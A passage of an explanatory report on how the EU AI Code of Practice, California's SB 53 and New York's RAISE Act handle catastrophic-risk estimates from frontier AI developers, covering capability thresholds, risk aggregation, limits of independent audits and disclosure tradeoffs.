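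A signatory may express its estimate in numbers or words. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The signatory must also set criteria for acceptable risk, include a safety margin and give its reasons for releasing the model. The margin should allow for tests that miss some of the model's abilities, for later improvements in those abilities and for people who get around its safeguards.

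Under California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material" and one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not define "foreseeable and material" numerically. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, along with their risk assessments and precautions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents.

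| Rule | What the developer must provide | Form of the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risk models and estimates, criteria for acceptable risk, reasons for release | Number or category, as the developer chooses |
| California SB 53 | Published capability thresholds, risk assessments and precautions | No fixed form |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework and incident reports | No fixed form |

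Unlike the FAA's guideline for aircraft failures, none of these rules sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. A developer can comply by publishing a reasoned judgement, and developers often describe a risk as "low". This avoids false precision, but readers cannot tell whether "low" means one in 100 or one in a million, and another company may call the same risk "moderate". Such a description is also hard to prove wrong after an accident or a near miss.

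In practice, companies mostly rely on capability thresholds. A developer might decide that a model needs stronger protection once it can substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies apply these thresholds differently. In their 2025 frameworks, Meta used some thresholds to decide when to stop development or withhold a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI used them to trigger particular safeguards. Many companies also left out the safety margin that the EU Code requires.

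Testers can check a capability threshold more directly than a probability of catastrophe. But the threshold covers only one step on the way to harm. To estimate the risk, a regulator would also need to know how many people would try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards would stop them and how much damage they would do.

Companies also tend to assess each risk separately, without deciding whether the total is acceptable. Ten risks of one in 1,000 add up to about one in 100, or less if the same failure could cause several of the harms. A developer could therefore accurately describe each risk as low and still release a system with a much larger overall risk.

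Independent assessors could examine these judgements, and the EU Code requires independent assessment under certain conditions. But the assessors' independence can be limited. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Assessors who can only submit questions to a model and read its answers also tend to miss risks that deeper access would reveal.

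Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted developers to disclose the assumptions and evidence behind their risk estimates, and to update an estimate when a new capability or attack undermines one of those assumptions. An outside expert could then challenge a particular claim, such as how often a safeguard fails, instead of disputing a general description of the risk as "low". But full disclosure could help attackers, because a detailed risk model describes how an attack might succeed. The participants therefore favoured publishing the main findings and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies.
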